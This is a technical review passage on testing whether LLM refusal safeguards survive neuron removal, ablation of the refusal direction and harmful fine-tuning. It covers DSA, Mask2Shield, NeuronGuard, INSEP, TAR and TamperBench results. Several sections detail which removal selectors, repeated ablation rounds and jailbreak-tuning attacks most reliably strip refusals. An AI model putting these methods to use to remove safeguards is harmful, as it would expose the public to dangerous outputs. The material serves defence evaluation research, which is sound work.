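A person who asks the same question many times can recover more than these percentages suggest. Sampling 64 answers per question recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4 and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, so the defence does little to protect Qwen3.5-27B against someone who keeps asking. These percentages are rough because the tests used only 24 prompts per model. After further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen3-14B for complying, without checking whether its answers were correct, 53% to 63% of its answers still had fatal flaws.

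Like DDO, the defence is only useful for a first release, before anyone else has the original model. Russinovich also excludes attackers who already have reliable information on the subject and can use it to correct the model. A chemistry procedure that fails can still injure the person who follows it or anyone nearby. Russinovich says safe deployment would need stronger control over what the false answers contain.

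The defense also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because the false answers appear only after someone changes the weights. A user who tricks the released model with a prompt gets whatever the original model would have said.

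## Testing whether refusal survives the removal of neurons

A developer who has trained a model to refuse without its main safety neurons needs to check that the training worked before releasing the weights. The basic test is to find the model's safety neurons, remove them, send the model harmful requests, and count the harmful answers. Most of the results below come from the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a public test set, and use Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

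It is easy to run this test badly, and most of the possible mistakes make the model look safer than it is. A fair version has five steps:

1. Search for safety neurons in the finished, defended model instead of reusing the list from training.
2. Repeat the test with selectors that played no part in the training.
3. After each removal, search the remaining neurons and remove more.
4. Measure the model's ordinary abilities after the removal, as well as its refusals.
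5. Count incoherent answers separately from refusals and harmful answers.

The evaluator should also run these steps on the original model and on a copy with ordinary refusal training. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of a good result is due to the defence.

### Looking in the right places

An evaluator who removes only the neurons on the developer's list repeats the damage used in training. If training had moved refusal from those 3,000 neurons to 50 others, removing the 3,000 would not affect refusal and the model would pass the test, but a new search could find the 50. The DSA, Mask2Shield and NeuronGuard papers all report new searches of the finished models.

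Ying and colleagues used the same search settings for the original and the defended models. This makes the comparison fair. But someone trying to remove refusal would adjust the settings to suit the defended model, so the results could understate the risk.

A fresh search can still miss neurons if it uses only one kind of selector. Xie and colleagues' main test combines two selectors that compare activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On this test, Llama-3.2-3B looked fairly safe with either SafeNeuron or ordinary safety training, giving 20 and 22 harmful answers respectively. The counts rose to 304 and 305 with a gradient-based selector, and to 303 and 304 with Wanda. SafeNeuron uses the same two measures as the main test to choose which neurons to freeze, so the main test alone checks it only against its own selectors.

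DSA held up much better, with 7 harmful answers in the main test, 15 with the gradient-based selector and 9 with Wanda. The gradient-based result is slightly less impressive because DSA's own selector also uses gradients. Wanda is a more independent check because it doesn't use them.

Gao and colleagues tested NeuronGuard in a similar way. Since NeuronGuard finds its neurons with linear classifiers, they tried a selector built from small neural networks, which can detect neurons that matter only in combination. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 75% without a defence, 33% with SafeNeuron and 5% with NeuronGuard.

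### Searching again after each removal

A model might have two small groups of neurons, either of which can produce a refusal alone. While the first group is working, a selector may give the second group low scores, because the model can refuse without it. An evaluator who removes the first group and sees that the model still refuses could wrongly conclude that refusal is widely spread. Running the selector again after the removal would find the second group, because refusals now depend on it.

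Gao and colleagues ran five rounds of searching and removal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Version | Attack success, one round | Attack success, five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89% | 83% |
| SafeNeuron | 22% | 42% |
| NeuronGuard | 4% | 9% |

Repeating the search roughly doubled the rate for both defended models. It didn't make the test harder for the undefended model, whose refusal had already failed in the first round. A single round is therefore most misleading for defended models, which are the ones this test is meant for.

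Ying and colleagues also ran a five-round test with a different selector, on models they had retrained for it. On 100 held-out prompts, the defended Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 4% after the first round and 12% after the fifth, compared with published results of 82% and 96% for the original model. The defended Qwen2.5-7B ended at 0% and Gemma-2-9B at 1%. Mask2Shield helps all three models, although Llama's rate was still rising when the test stopped.

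DSA's repeated test was shorter. Xie and colleagues found that the model still refused after two successive rounds of removal, and that it relied on a different set of neurons across the layers after each one. Two rounds aren't many, since nobody knows in advance how many backups a model has. It would be better to keep removing neurons until the model can no longer do ordinary work.

### Checking what the damaged model can still do

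Removing neurons can damage a model so badly that it can't write any useful answer, including a harmful one. If the evaluator measures only harmful answers, the damaged model gets a perfect safety score. The damage also matters to the person trying to remove refusal, who wants a working model.

Xie and colleagues checked this for two DSA models. After the removal, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 61.3% on ARC and rose from 80.7% to 81.8% on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-3B lost less than one point on each benchmark. It became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 9.6 to 11.5, but it still answered 95% of harmless requests. These models therefore gave few harmful answers because they refused, not because they had lost their general abilities.

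The accuracy figures for NeuronGuard come from the intact models, so they don't show whether a model could still sort film reviews after losing its safety neurons.

Coalson and Hong tested how removing neurons affects both refusal and ability. They combined 12 cutoffs for neurons that matter for safety with 12 for neurons that matter for ordinary use, and measured attack success and accuracy after each of the 144 removals. They then plotted the highest accuracy at each level of attack success. The plot shows how accurate a model could remain after someone makes it answer a given share of harmful requests, which is more useful than the result of a single removal.

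Incoherent answers need their own count because judges handle them unpredictably. Ying and colleagues removed larger and larger shares of the neurons from a defended Llama-3.2-1B. One model judged whether each of the 313 answers was harmful, and another judged whether it was meaningful text at all:

| Share of neurons removed | Harmful answers | Meaningful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 313 |
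| 1% | 2 | 313 |
| 2% | 11 | 313 |
| 5% | 18 | 213 |
| 10% | 16 | 0 |

The bottom two rows differ clearly only in the last column. The model in the last row had stopped producing language. Its example answers repeat a short pattern for hundreds of characters, yet the judge labelled 16 of its answers harmful. In the 5% row, unreadable answers lower the attack success rate. The 18 harmful answers are 5.8% of all answers, but 8.5% of the readable ones if all 18 were meaningful.

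This is a fairly good result for the defence, because heavier removal destroyed the model's ability to write before it brought back many harmful answers. But the experiment covers only one small model and doesn't include the undefended version, which might also have lost the ability to write at 10%.

Another result suggests that evaluators should read some of the answers themselves. Before any removal, the defended Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.26 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.006 for the original model. Llama Guard found almost nothing harmful in the defended model's answers to other sets of requests. The StrongREJECT score stayed at 0.26 through all five rounds of removal, so the scorer is probably mis-scoring some habit in the model's refusals, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

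### What the tests found

Xie and colleagues give the most direct comparison of the methods. This table shows the harmful answers out of 313 after their main removal test, along with the ability scores of the intact models:

| Version | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-7B | ARC, 7B | GSM8K, 7B | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-14B | ARC, 14B | GSM8K, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 279 | 59.2% | 73.6% | 270 | 71.8% | 79.2% |
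| SN-Tune | 273 | 59.0% | 73.0% | 258 | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary safety training | 245 | 59.7% | 78.0% | 255 | 71.8% | 82.3% |
| SafeNeuron | 183 | 58.4% | 71.0% | 56 | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| DSA | 9 | 62.6% | 80.7% | 18 | 72.2% | 82.8% |

Strengthening the existing safety neurons did not help in this test, but spreading refusal over other neurons did. Ordinary safety training didn't create many backups either. It lowered the 7B model's harmful answers from 14 to 0 with all its neurons in place, but the model still gave 245 after the removal.

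However, the evidence against strengthening is weaker than it looks in the table. Before any neurons were removed, the SN-Tune version of the 7B model gave 16 harmful answers, two more than the original, and its ability scores hardly changed. The training seems to have had very little effect on this model, so the test doesn't show what successful strengthening would have achieved.

Ordinary training on the same data gave most of DSA's benefit, so spreading isn't the whole explanation for DSA's result either. The data also included answers to reasoning questions, which may explain why DSA improved the model at mathematics.

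SafeNeuron did far better on the 14B model than on the 7B model, perhaps because a larger model has more spare neurons that can take over when training freezes the main ones. The results for smaller models don't fully fit this explanation, since Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B gave 137 and 151 harmful answers with SafeNeuron, both fewer than the 7B model.

DSA had one clear failure, which appeared when Xie and colleagues tested models that accept images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B after the removal, DSA reduced the number of harmful answers to requests written inside an image from 228 to 20. For sexually explicit images, it reduced the number only from 243 to 231. The defended model gave 182 harmful answers to these images even with all its neurons in place, so DSA had never taught it to refuse them reliably.

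Ying and colleagues tested Mask2Shield on ten models. With neurons removed, the original models gave between 80 and 279 harmful answers, and the defended versions gave between 1 and 44. The defended versions averaged 16, compared with 108 for SafeNeuron. The defense's effect on ability varied a lot. GSM8K accuracy rose from 73.6% to 79.4% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell by a fifth, from 33.2% to 26.5%, for Gemma-7B.

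NeuronGuard mostly reduced accuracy by less. Compared with fine-tuning without a defence, it lowered accuracy by one to five points on nearly every combination of three models and four tasks. The largest drop was on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 65% to 58%. Switching off more neurons during training gives more protection but lowers accuracy further. When Gao and colleagues raised the share of neurons switched off from 5% to 25%, Llama's attack success rate after removal fell from 4% to zero, but its accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 84%.

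### Why every team's own method wins

DSA, Mask2Shield and NeuronGuard each perform best in its own paper, with small exceptions. For example, Gemma-7B gave 23 harmful answers with SafeNeuron and 30 with Mask2Shield.

This doesn't mean that anyone cheated. A team knows its own method best and keeps adjusting it until it works, but it usually runs rival methods with their published settings.

The papers' results are also less independent than they seem. Ying and colleagues copied their figures for SN-Tune, ordinary safety training and SafeNeuron from the SafeNeuron paper. The counts after removal in the DSA paper are identical to those in the SafeNeuron paper, so the match isn't a replication.

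Where papers report separate numbers, those numbers often disagree. In what should be the same removal test, the original Llama-3.2-3B gave 176 harmful answers in the DSA paper and 236 in the Mask2Shield paper. The original Gemma-7B gave 62 and 210, respectively. For SafeNeuron on Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate was 58% in the DSA paper but 21% in the NeuronGuard paper, which used a different selector to choose the neurons to remove.

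It is therefore hard to say which method is best. Mask2Shield has a lower count than DSA on Llama-3.2-1B (4 against 37) but a higher one on Qwen2.5-7B (35 against 9). In every paper, training with neurons switched off greatly reduces the count, usually from most requests to fewer than one in seven. A gap that large is unlikely to come only from generous settings, but the ranking of the three methods could easily change if an independent group tested them all under one protocol.

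### Removing the refusal direction instead

A model can pass every neuron test and still lose its refusals when someone removes the refusal direction, because many neurons can write along that one direction. Suppose this is true of the 100 neurons in the earlier example, which each contribute 0.1 to a total refusal margin of 10. Removing any ten of them leaves a margin of 9, but removing the direction reduces it to 0.

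DSA's results match this pattern for one model but not for another. After Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction, Qwen2.5-7B gave 299 harmful answers without a defence and 289 with DSA, so DSA gave almost no protection. They describe DSA as "competitive" on this test, which is true only because the other methods did about as badly, at 295 or 296. On Llama-3.2-3B, DSA reduced the count from 133 to 17, compared with 55 for ordinary safety training and 113 for SafeNeuron.

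Nobody has explained the difference between the two models. Perhaps Llama's new refusal neurons write in several directions and Qwen's in only one. Llama was also easier to protect, since removing the direction made the original model answer fewer than half of the requests. Ying and colleagues say they tested Mask2Shield against removing neurons, not directions.

Training against the removal of directions gives better protection against that attack. Coalson and Hong removed the refusal direction from four models after fail-closed training, and the average attack success rate was 2.5%, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for other defences. The rate depended on how they found the direction. For Llama3-8B, it was 0% when they averaged activations and 17% when they used optimization. Both methods gave more than 90% on the original model.

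In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison, with seven defences, five attacks and eight models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks remove refusal directions in different ways. The fifth writes the start of the model's answer, using agreeable words such as "Sure, here is". The defences don't work on individual neurons and the attacks don't remove them, so the comparison gives only indirect evidence about neuron-level defences.

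Their own defence, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that an attacker would find. It trains a low-rank correction to reduce

separability = (average on harmful − average on harmless)² / (variance on harmful + variance on harmless)

where all four quantities describe activations along the refusal direction. Other parts of the loss keep the model's refusals and its ordinary answers as they were. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between the two averages shrank from 2.13 to 0.09, while the typical spread grew from 0.39 to 1.33. If both groups have the same spread, separability falls from about 15 to 0.002.

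The model can still tell the two kinds of request apart, since a better linear classifier separated them almost perfectly even after the training. But removing the direction this classifier used hardly affected refusal, and the average harm score was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To avoid rewarding broken models, Brugere and colleagues combine several measures into one score:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

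Directness is the share of answers that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Because the formula takes the minimum, a high score on one quality can't offset a low score on another. A model with a harm score of 0.05, perfect coherence, directness of 0.6, over-refusal of 0.1 and undamaged knowledge would get 0.95 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.57.

These are the averages over the models. The second column gives the average harm for whichever attack worked best against that defence overall:

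| Defence | Harm, all attacks | Harm, worst attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| RR, which diverts harmful activations | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ART, which trains with a direction removed | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| LAT, which trains with disturbed activations | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Booster, made to resist harmful fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| No defence | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
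| ReFAT, which trains with a direction removed | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Truong's refusal aliases show why the combined score is necessary. They have the second-lowest harm in the table but the lowest combined score, because they often damaged the model. On Gemma-2-2B their harm was 0.007, but only 17% of the answers addressed the question. LAT reached a harm of 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B by refusing 86% of harmless requests.

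The comparison also supports testing with several attacks, because testing with only one can make a model look safer than it is. LAT was nearly immune to the attack that supplies the start of the answer, with an average harm of 0.003, but scored 0.44 after the standard removal of the refusal direction.

ReFAT did worse than no defence, though this may be due more to the implementation than to the idea. Coalson and Hong left it out of their own comparison because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results.

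INSEP also scored best in its own paper's comparison, where the other methods ran with their default settings. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, RR's combined score rose from 0.46 to 0.76, compared with INSEP's 0.86. The attacks also found the refusal direction using prompts that overlapped heavily with INSEP's training prompts, although a check on Llama-3.2-1B with different prompts gave equally low harm.

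INSEP had a larger weakness when the attacker could look for the direction at any of the last five token positions instead of only the last one. Its worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B was then 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions lowered the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps.

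## Testing whether the safeguard survives further training

A model that passes every neuron-removal test may still stop refusing after further training, because training can add to a model as well as take away from it, whereas removing neurons can only take away.

In the earlier model, 100 neurons share a refusal margin of 10. If training on harmful examples changes other neurons so that they add 12 in favour of compliance, the margin drops to −2 and the probability of refusal to about 12%, even though all 100 safety neurons still work as before. Spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't help in this case, because the probability of refusal depends only on the total margin.

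This kind of training also produces a large gradient when the model refuses confidently. For the earlier model, which refuses with a probability of 98.2%, training on an answer to the harmful request gives a gradient of 0.982, about 55 times the 0.018 from training on another refusal.

### Neuron-level defences and retraining

Most researchers working on neuron-level refusal haven't tested whether it survives further training. Ying and colleagues designed Mask2Shield to resist an attacker who deletes a limited number of neurons and doesn't retrain the model, and they acknowledge that their results don't show robustness to retraining. Muhamed and colleagues also leave retraining out of their threat model for DDO.

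NeuronGuard has a broader threat model. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the weights and can change the model's internal parameters, but their main tests cover only five kinds of jailbreak and one method of removing neurons. The two attacks they designed with full knowledge of NeuronGuard also remove neurons. The main results for SafeNeuron and DSA come from removing neurons or the refusal direction too. There is therefore little direct evidence, and possibly none, on whether distributed refusal survives deliberate training on harmful examples.

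But researchers have tested many other defences this way, including one that strengthens safety neurons. Those results are the best available guide to what a developer should expect.

### Simulating the retraining in advance

Mask2Shield prepares a model for missing neurons by training it with neurons missing. Tamper-resistant safeguards, or TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, apply the same idea to retraining. The training has two levels, one inside the other:

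1. Copy the current model and train the copy on harmful examples for K steps.
2. Measure how much the copy has learned.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less, while the original keeps its refusals and its ordinary abilities.
4. Repeat with the adjusted model.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the general form of such a defence as

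loss = alignment loss(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

where θ stands for the weights that the developer will release and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack. The alignment loss covers refusals and ordinary tasks. R is a penalty that is high when the attack has worked, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose two versions of a model both refuse harmful requests. Both have an average loss of 3.0 on harmful answers, which means that they give each token of such an answer a probability of about 5%. After a simulated attack, version A has a loss of 0.5 (a probability of about 61%) and version B has a loss of 2.6 (about 7%). Ordinary refusal training doesn't distinguish between them, since they behave alike before the attack, but two-level training favours B because its loss stays higher afterwards.

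Henderson and colleagues had proposed training against simulated attacks in 2023, under the name self-destructing models. Both methods are meant to keep the model bad at the harmful task even after someone trains it for that task. Depending on the version, the penalty keeps the loss on harmful answers high or the model's predictions close to random guessing.

Later defences take "self-destructing" more literally, by trying to make harmful training ruin the model. SEAM, for instance, trains the model so that the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. A training step that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at ordinary tasks.

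The weakness of simulation is that K has to be small. If each adjustment follows a simulated attack of K = 64 steps, 500 adjustments require 32,000 steps of simulated training. Simulating attacks of 3,375 steps, the length Zloczower and colleagues used in their tests, would require about 1.7 million. A real attacker has to run the long attack only once and can choose its length after seeing the released model.

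### The 2024 durability study

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of these defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other groups tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues found one reason for this gap. They retested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi's team changed the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and the data, all of which a person fine-tuning a model would vary anyway. Each kind of change could overturn a conclusion from the original papers. The defences had worked against the training runs their developers tried, but a slightly different run often got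 past them.

Russinovich notes that some defences against retraining, including TAR and SEAM, have also failed against methods that need no training.

### TamperBench's results

Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026 so that researchers could test defences under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Two of these fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and the ninth disturbs its internal activations while it runs.

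For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a model that has lost too much ability may comply with every request and still be little help to anyone. Without the limit, the setting with the highest harm score for Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

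All 21 models failed, each with a worst result above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The worst results for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90.

The most damaging method was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. It had the highest harm score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA, and the other three kinds of harmful training averaged 0.76 to 0.79. Disturbing the activations did comparatively little to the 7B and 8B models. The six kinds of harmful training had similar scores, so a defence that stops only one or two of them gives little protection, because an attacker can switch to another.

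Post-training had no consistent effect on how easily a model lost its safeguards. It seemed to help Qwen3-4B slightly: the post-trained model averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base version, where lower is safer. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models were usually more harmful than the base models after tampering. They refused about as often, but their harmful answers were better, so teaching a model to write useful answers can make it more dangerous once someone removes its refusals.

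In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After LoRA training on harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version scored 0.83.

### How the defences did

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence already in the weights. Hossain and colleagues downloaded these models from the defences' developers. The defences included ReFAT, LAT and RR, which also appeared in the comparison of defences against removing the refusal direction. All five models reached at least 0.74.

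TAR did best of the five on the worst attack, lowering the harm score by 0.12. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of the drop, and wrong answers for the rest. CRL, which extends RR, kept the model's abilities and lowered average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious tampering, average harm was 0.85 with or without CRL.

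They then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. One was RSN-Tune, which strengthens safety neurons that other tasks don't need. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, RSN-Tune and three other defences had average harm scores under malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. RSN-Tune is meant to protect against harmless fine-tuning, so its result is unsurprising. The result is weaker evidence about DSA or Mask2Shield, which spread refusal instead of strengthening it.

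A rebuilt version of TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two of the remaining defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, and their average harm scores were still at least 0.70.

These defences ran with the settings from their original papers, which may be unfair to them. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR, using a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. The results depended heavily on the model:

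| Defence and model | Harm after weak attack, no defence | Harm after weak attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B base | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

After full-strength LoRA training, every version scored at least 0.82, with or without tuned settings. A tuned defence could still be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers, which can limit the number of training steps and screen the data, while the developer of an open-weight model can't do either.

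TamperBench tests refusal safeguards. It does not include models that never learned the dangerous knowledge, which hold up much better under retraining. Most of the models it tests are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### What happens when training continues

An attacker who fails after 500 training steps can keep training. To test the effect of longer training, Zloczower and colleagues applied each of six defences to four models and trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs with a defence, and measured harm and ability at 21 points in each run.

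The six defences rely on quite different ideas:

| Defence | What its training aims for |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Refusals that survive small disturbances to the model's activations |
| VAA | Refusals that survive small changes to the weights, with extra attention to the examples the model handles worst |
| SAM-unlearning | Unlearning that survives small changes to the weights |
| Booster | A model that learns little from one simulated harmful step |
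| CTRAP | A model that answers ordinary requests with an error token after one simulated harmful step |
| SDD | Fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that undoing them also damages the ability to follow instructions |

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

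Harm alone doesn't show whether the attacker got a useful model, so the table also includes average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. All four runs used the highest learning rate.

| Model and defence | Harm at the end | Accuracy at release | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Vaccine | 0.39 | 45% | 54% |
| Zephyr-7B, CTRAP | 0.52 | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, VAA | 0.24 | 46% | 26% |
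| Zephyr-7B, VAA | At most 0.07 | 43% | 38% |

Vaccine failed completely on Llama 2, because the attacked model became both harmful and more accurate. VAA did much better on Qwen3. The attacked model became somewhat harmful, but its accuracy fell to about 25%, the chance level for four-option questions, so it was of very little use to the attacker.

VAA on Zephyr was the only clear success. Its harm score never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the protection lowered the model's starting accuracy from 66% to 43%.

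Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the limited conditions for which each defence prepares the model. Some defences protect against small changes, some protect against a short simulated attack, and others rely on a link between harmful and ordinary behaviour that the developer trained in. Nothing maintains this protection after release, so enough further training takes the model outside those conditions.

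The same explanation applies to training with neurons switched off. Mask2Shield, NeuronGuard and DSA prepare a model for the loss of certain neurons while the rest of its weights stay the same. Their loss functions don't account for changes to those remaining weights. These methods could still slow retraining somewhat, for instance if undoing refusal in many places takes more training steps than undoing it in a few, but nobody has shown this.

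The study's runs each used a single random seed, and all of them used the same harmful data and the same kind of training. An attacker who varied these would probably do better, so the results may make the defences look stronger than they are. The results also don't show whether VAA would have survived a longer run on Zephyr.

### Why refusal rebounds

Refusal can weaken quickly even when the new training has nothing to do with safety. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of this. Let S be the probability that the model responds safely. They show that a small step of fine-tuning changes S by an amount proportional to

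S × (1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

The drive is the effect of the new data, and it is positive if the data resembles the model's safe responses more than its unsafe ones. The rebound depends only on the model's current state. In the simplest version of the theory it is

rebound = −S × N_safe + (1 − S) × N_unsafe

where N measures how narrow a set of responses is. To get N, square the probability of each possible next token and add up the squares. If a model starts every refusal with the same word, N_safe is 1. If it chooses equally among ten openings, N_safe is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1.

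Suppose S is 0.9 and N_unsafe is 0.1. With ten equally likely openings, the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. With a single opening, it is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89, about 11 times as strong. The minus sign means the model tends to become less safe. If the new data is harmless and unrelated to safety, the drive is close to zero and the rebound can outweigh it. This could help explain why customers so often weaken refusal by accident.

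To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained base models to respond safely and then trained them on unsafe responses. The models quickly went back to behaving roughly as they had before the safety training, however long that training had lasted. More of the same safety training is therefore unlikely to make refusal last.

Varied safe responses seem to help more. In a comparison of four sets of safe responses, ranging from one fixed template to a mixture of styles, models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, whether further training used unsafe responses or ordinary instructions. This may be a problem for NeuronGuard, because Gao and colleagues train it toward a fixed refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." The wording of that refusal is narrow even if it depends on thousands of neurons. Varying the refusals would be easy to test.

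The rebound works in both directions. Models that had learned to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of training on good responses. But when the researchers restored models to their original level of behaviour and then repeated the first round of training, the models learned faster than they had the first time, especially if the first round had been long. This should make it easier to repair refusal after harmless fine-tuning. It also means that a repaired model that once misbehaved can do so again after very little training, even if it passes every test.

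The theory relies on an approximation that may fail over long training runs, and it covers only training on example answers, so it doesn't yet apply to models that learned to refuse through DPO or reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues also couldn't measure the two forces directly in a large model, so they checked only that the models behaved as the theory predicts.

### Measuring the cost of removing a safeguard

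Since nearly every safeguard fails eventually, "does it survive retraining?" is a poor question to ask of one. It is more useful to ask how much the retraining costs. A developer can choose a level of harm, such as a StrongREJECT score of 0.5, and a minimum level of ability, and then find

cost = lowest cost, over all the settings tried, of reaching that harm while keeping that ability

The same search on an undefended copy gives a baseline. The difference between the two costs is what the safeguard adds.

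Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 steps of training cost $2, and that the evaluator tries three settings on each model:

| Setting | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 steps, $1.00 | 1,000 steps, $20.00 |
| B | 60 steps, $1.20 | 200 steps, $4.00 |
| C | 40 steps, $0.80 | 150 steps, $3.00, but with too little ability left |

An attacker would use the cheapest setting that works. For the undefended model, that is C, which costs $0.80. For the defended model, C leaves a model that isn't useful enough, so the attacker would use B, which costs $4.00. The safeguard therefore makes retraining five times as expensive, but a developer who tested only setting A would report that it makes it 20 times as expensive.

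The result can also depend on the random seed. If setting B works with only one seed in four, and a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the attacker needs four runs on average, at a total cost of $16. An evaluator who tried only one seed would have a three in four chance of missing that setting B can work.

The cost of removing the safeguard also includes finding a good setting. Trying 40 settings at up to $20 each would cost at most $800, which might put off a casual user. But only one person has to pay this, because once they upload the retrained model, everyone else can download it for free, as people already do with "uncensored" variants. A safeguard that adds a few hundred dollars to the cost therefore protects mostly against people who would retrain a model themselves rather than look for one that is already retrained.

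The search should cover at least everything Qi and colleagues varied, along with the learning rate and the number of steps. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harm and ability throughout training instead of reporting them at only one stopping point. They also borrow a check from research on image classifiers, in which the tester doubles the length of the attack. If the attack then succeeds more often, the first test was too short.

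The evaluator must also decide how much ability a model has to keep for an attack to count as successful. Hossain and colleagues measured each model's loss of ability from its own starting point. By that rule, an attack on the TAR model could count as successful even if it left the model with an MMLU-Pro accuracy of about 16%, which would make it of little use to an attacker. If the evaluator uses the undefended model's ability as the standard instead, a defence can score well by ruining the model before release. Reporting the released model's ability alongside the effort needed to remove the safeguard deals with both problems.

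Protecting refusal only in the chat model would achieve little if the developer has also released the base model, because an attacker can train the base model to answer harmful requests instead. In TamperBench, Qwen3-4B's base version reached a harm score of 0.89 under the worst attack, compared with 0.85 for the post-trained version. A safeguard would also achieve little if another developer offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

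### Comparing with a model that never had the safeguard

Besides measuring the defence's drawbacks, an undefended copy helps identify changes that harmful training causes regardless of the defence. Russinovich encountered such changes with Fool's Gold, the method that makes a model's dangerous answers unreliable once someone removes its refusals. After that removal, 83% of a defended Qwen3-14B's answers had a fatal flaw. Further training on correct, harmless examples lowered this to 42%.

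After extra training on harmless data, the defended model got 16% of critical details right, the same share as before, compared with 52% for an undefended model without extra training. The training appeared to undo half of the defence because the answers had become vaguer, so fewer of them contained an error that the judge would count as fatal.

Russinovich gave the undefended copy the same extra training, which raised its share of fatally flawed answers from 20% to about 34%. The difference between the two models shrank from 63 percentage points to 8. After the extra training, 42% of the defended model's answers were still fatally flawed, but Fool's Gold accounts for only about 8 of those 42 points.

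When the extra training used dangerous answers from another model, the defended model and the undefended copy each got 38% of the critical details right, so the defence no longer made a measurable difference to this score. Both still did worse than the undefended model without extra training.

The equivalent comparison for a model with deleted knowledge is with a model that never learned it, as in the biology experiments.

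### Judging a release by the worst version of the model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and asked how dangerous the model could then become, rather than trying to show that the refusals would last.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous abilities. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

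This test avoids the main difficulty with measuring tamper resistance, because the decision doesn't depend on a safeguard continuing to work. It also measures abilities directly. A model can get a high StrongREJECT score by giving specific and convincing answers to harmful requests, without knowing enough to help anyone make a weapon.

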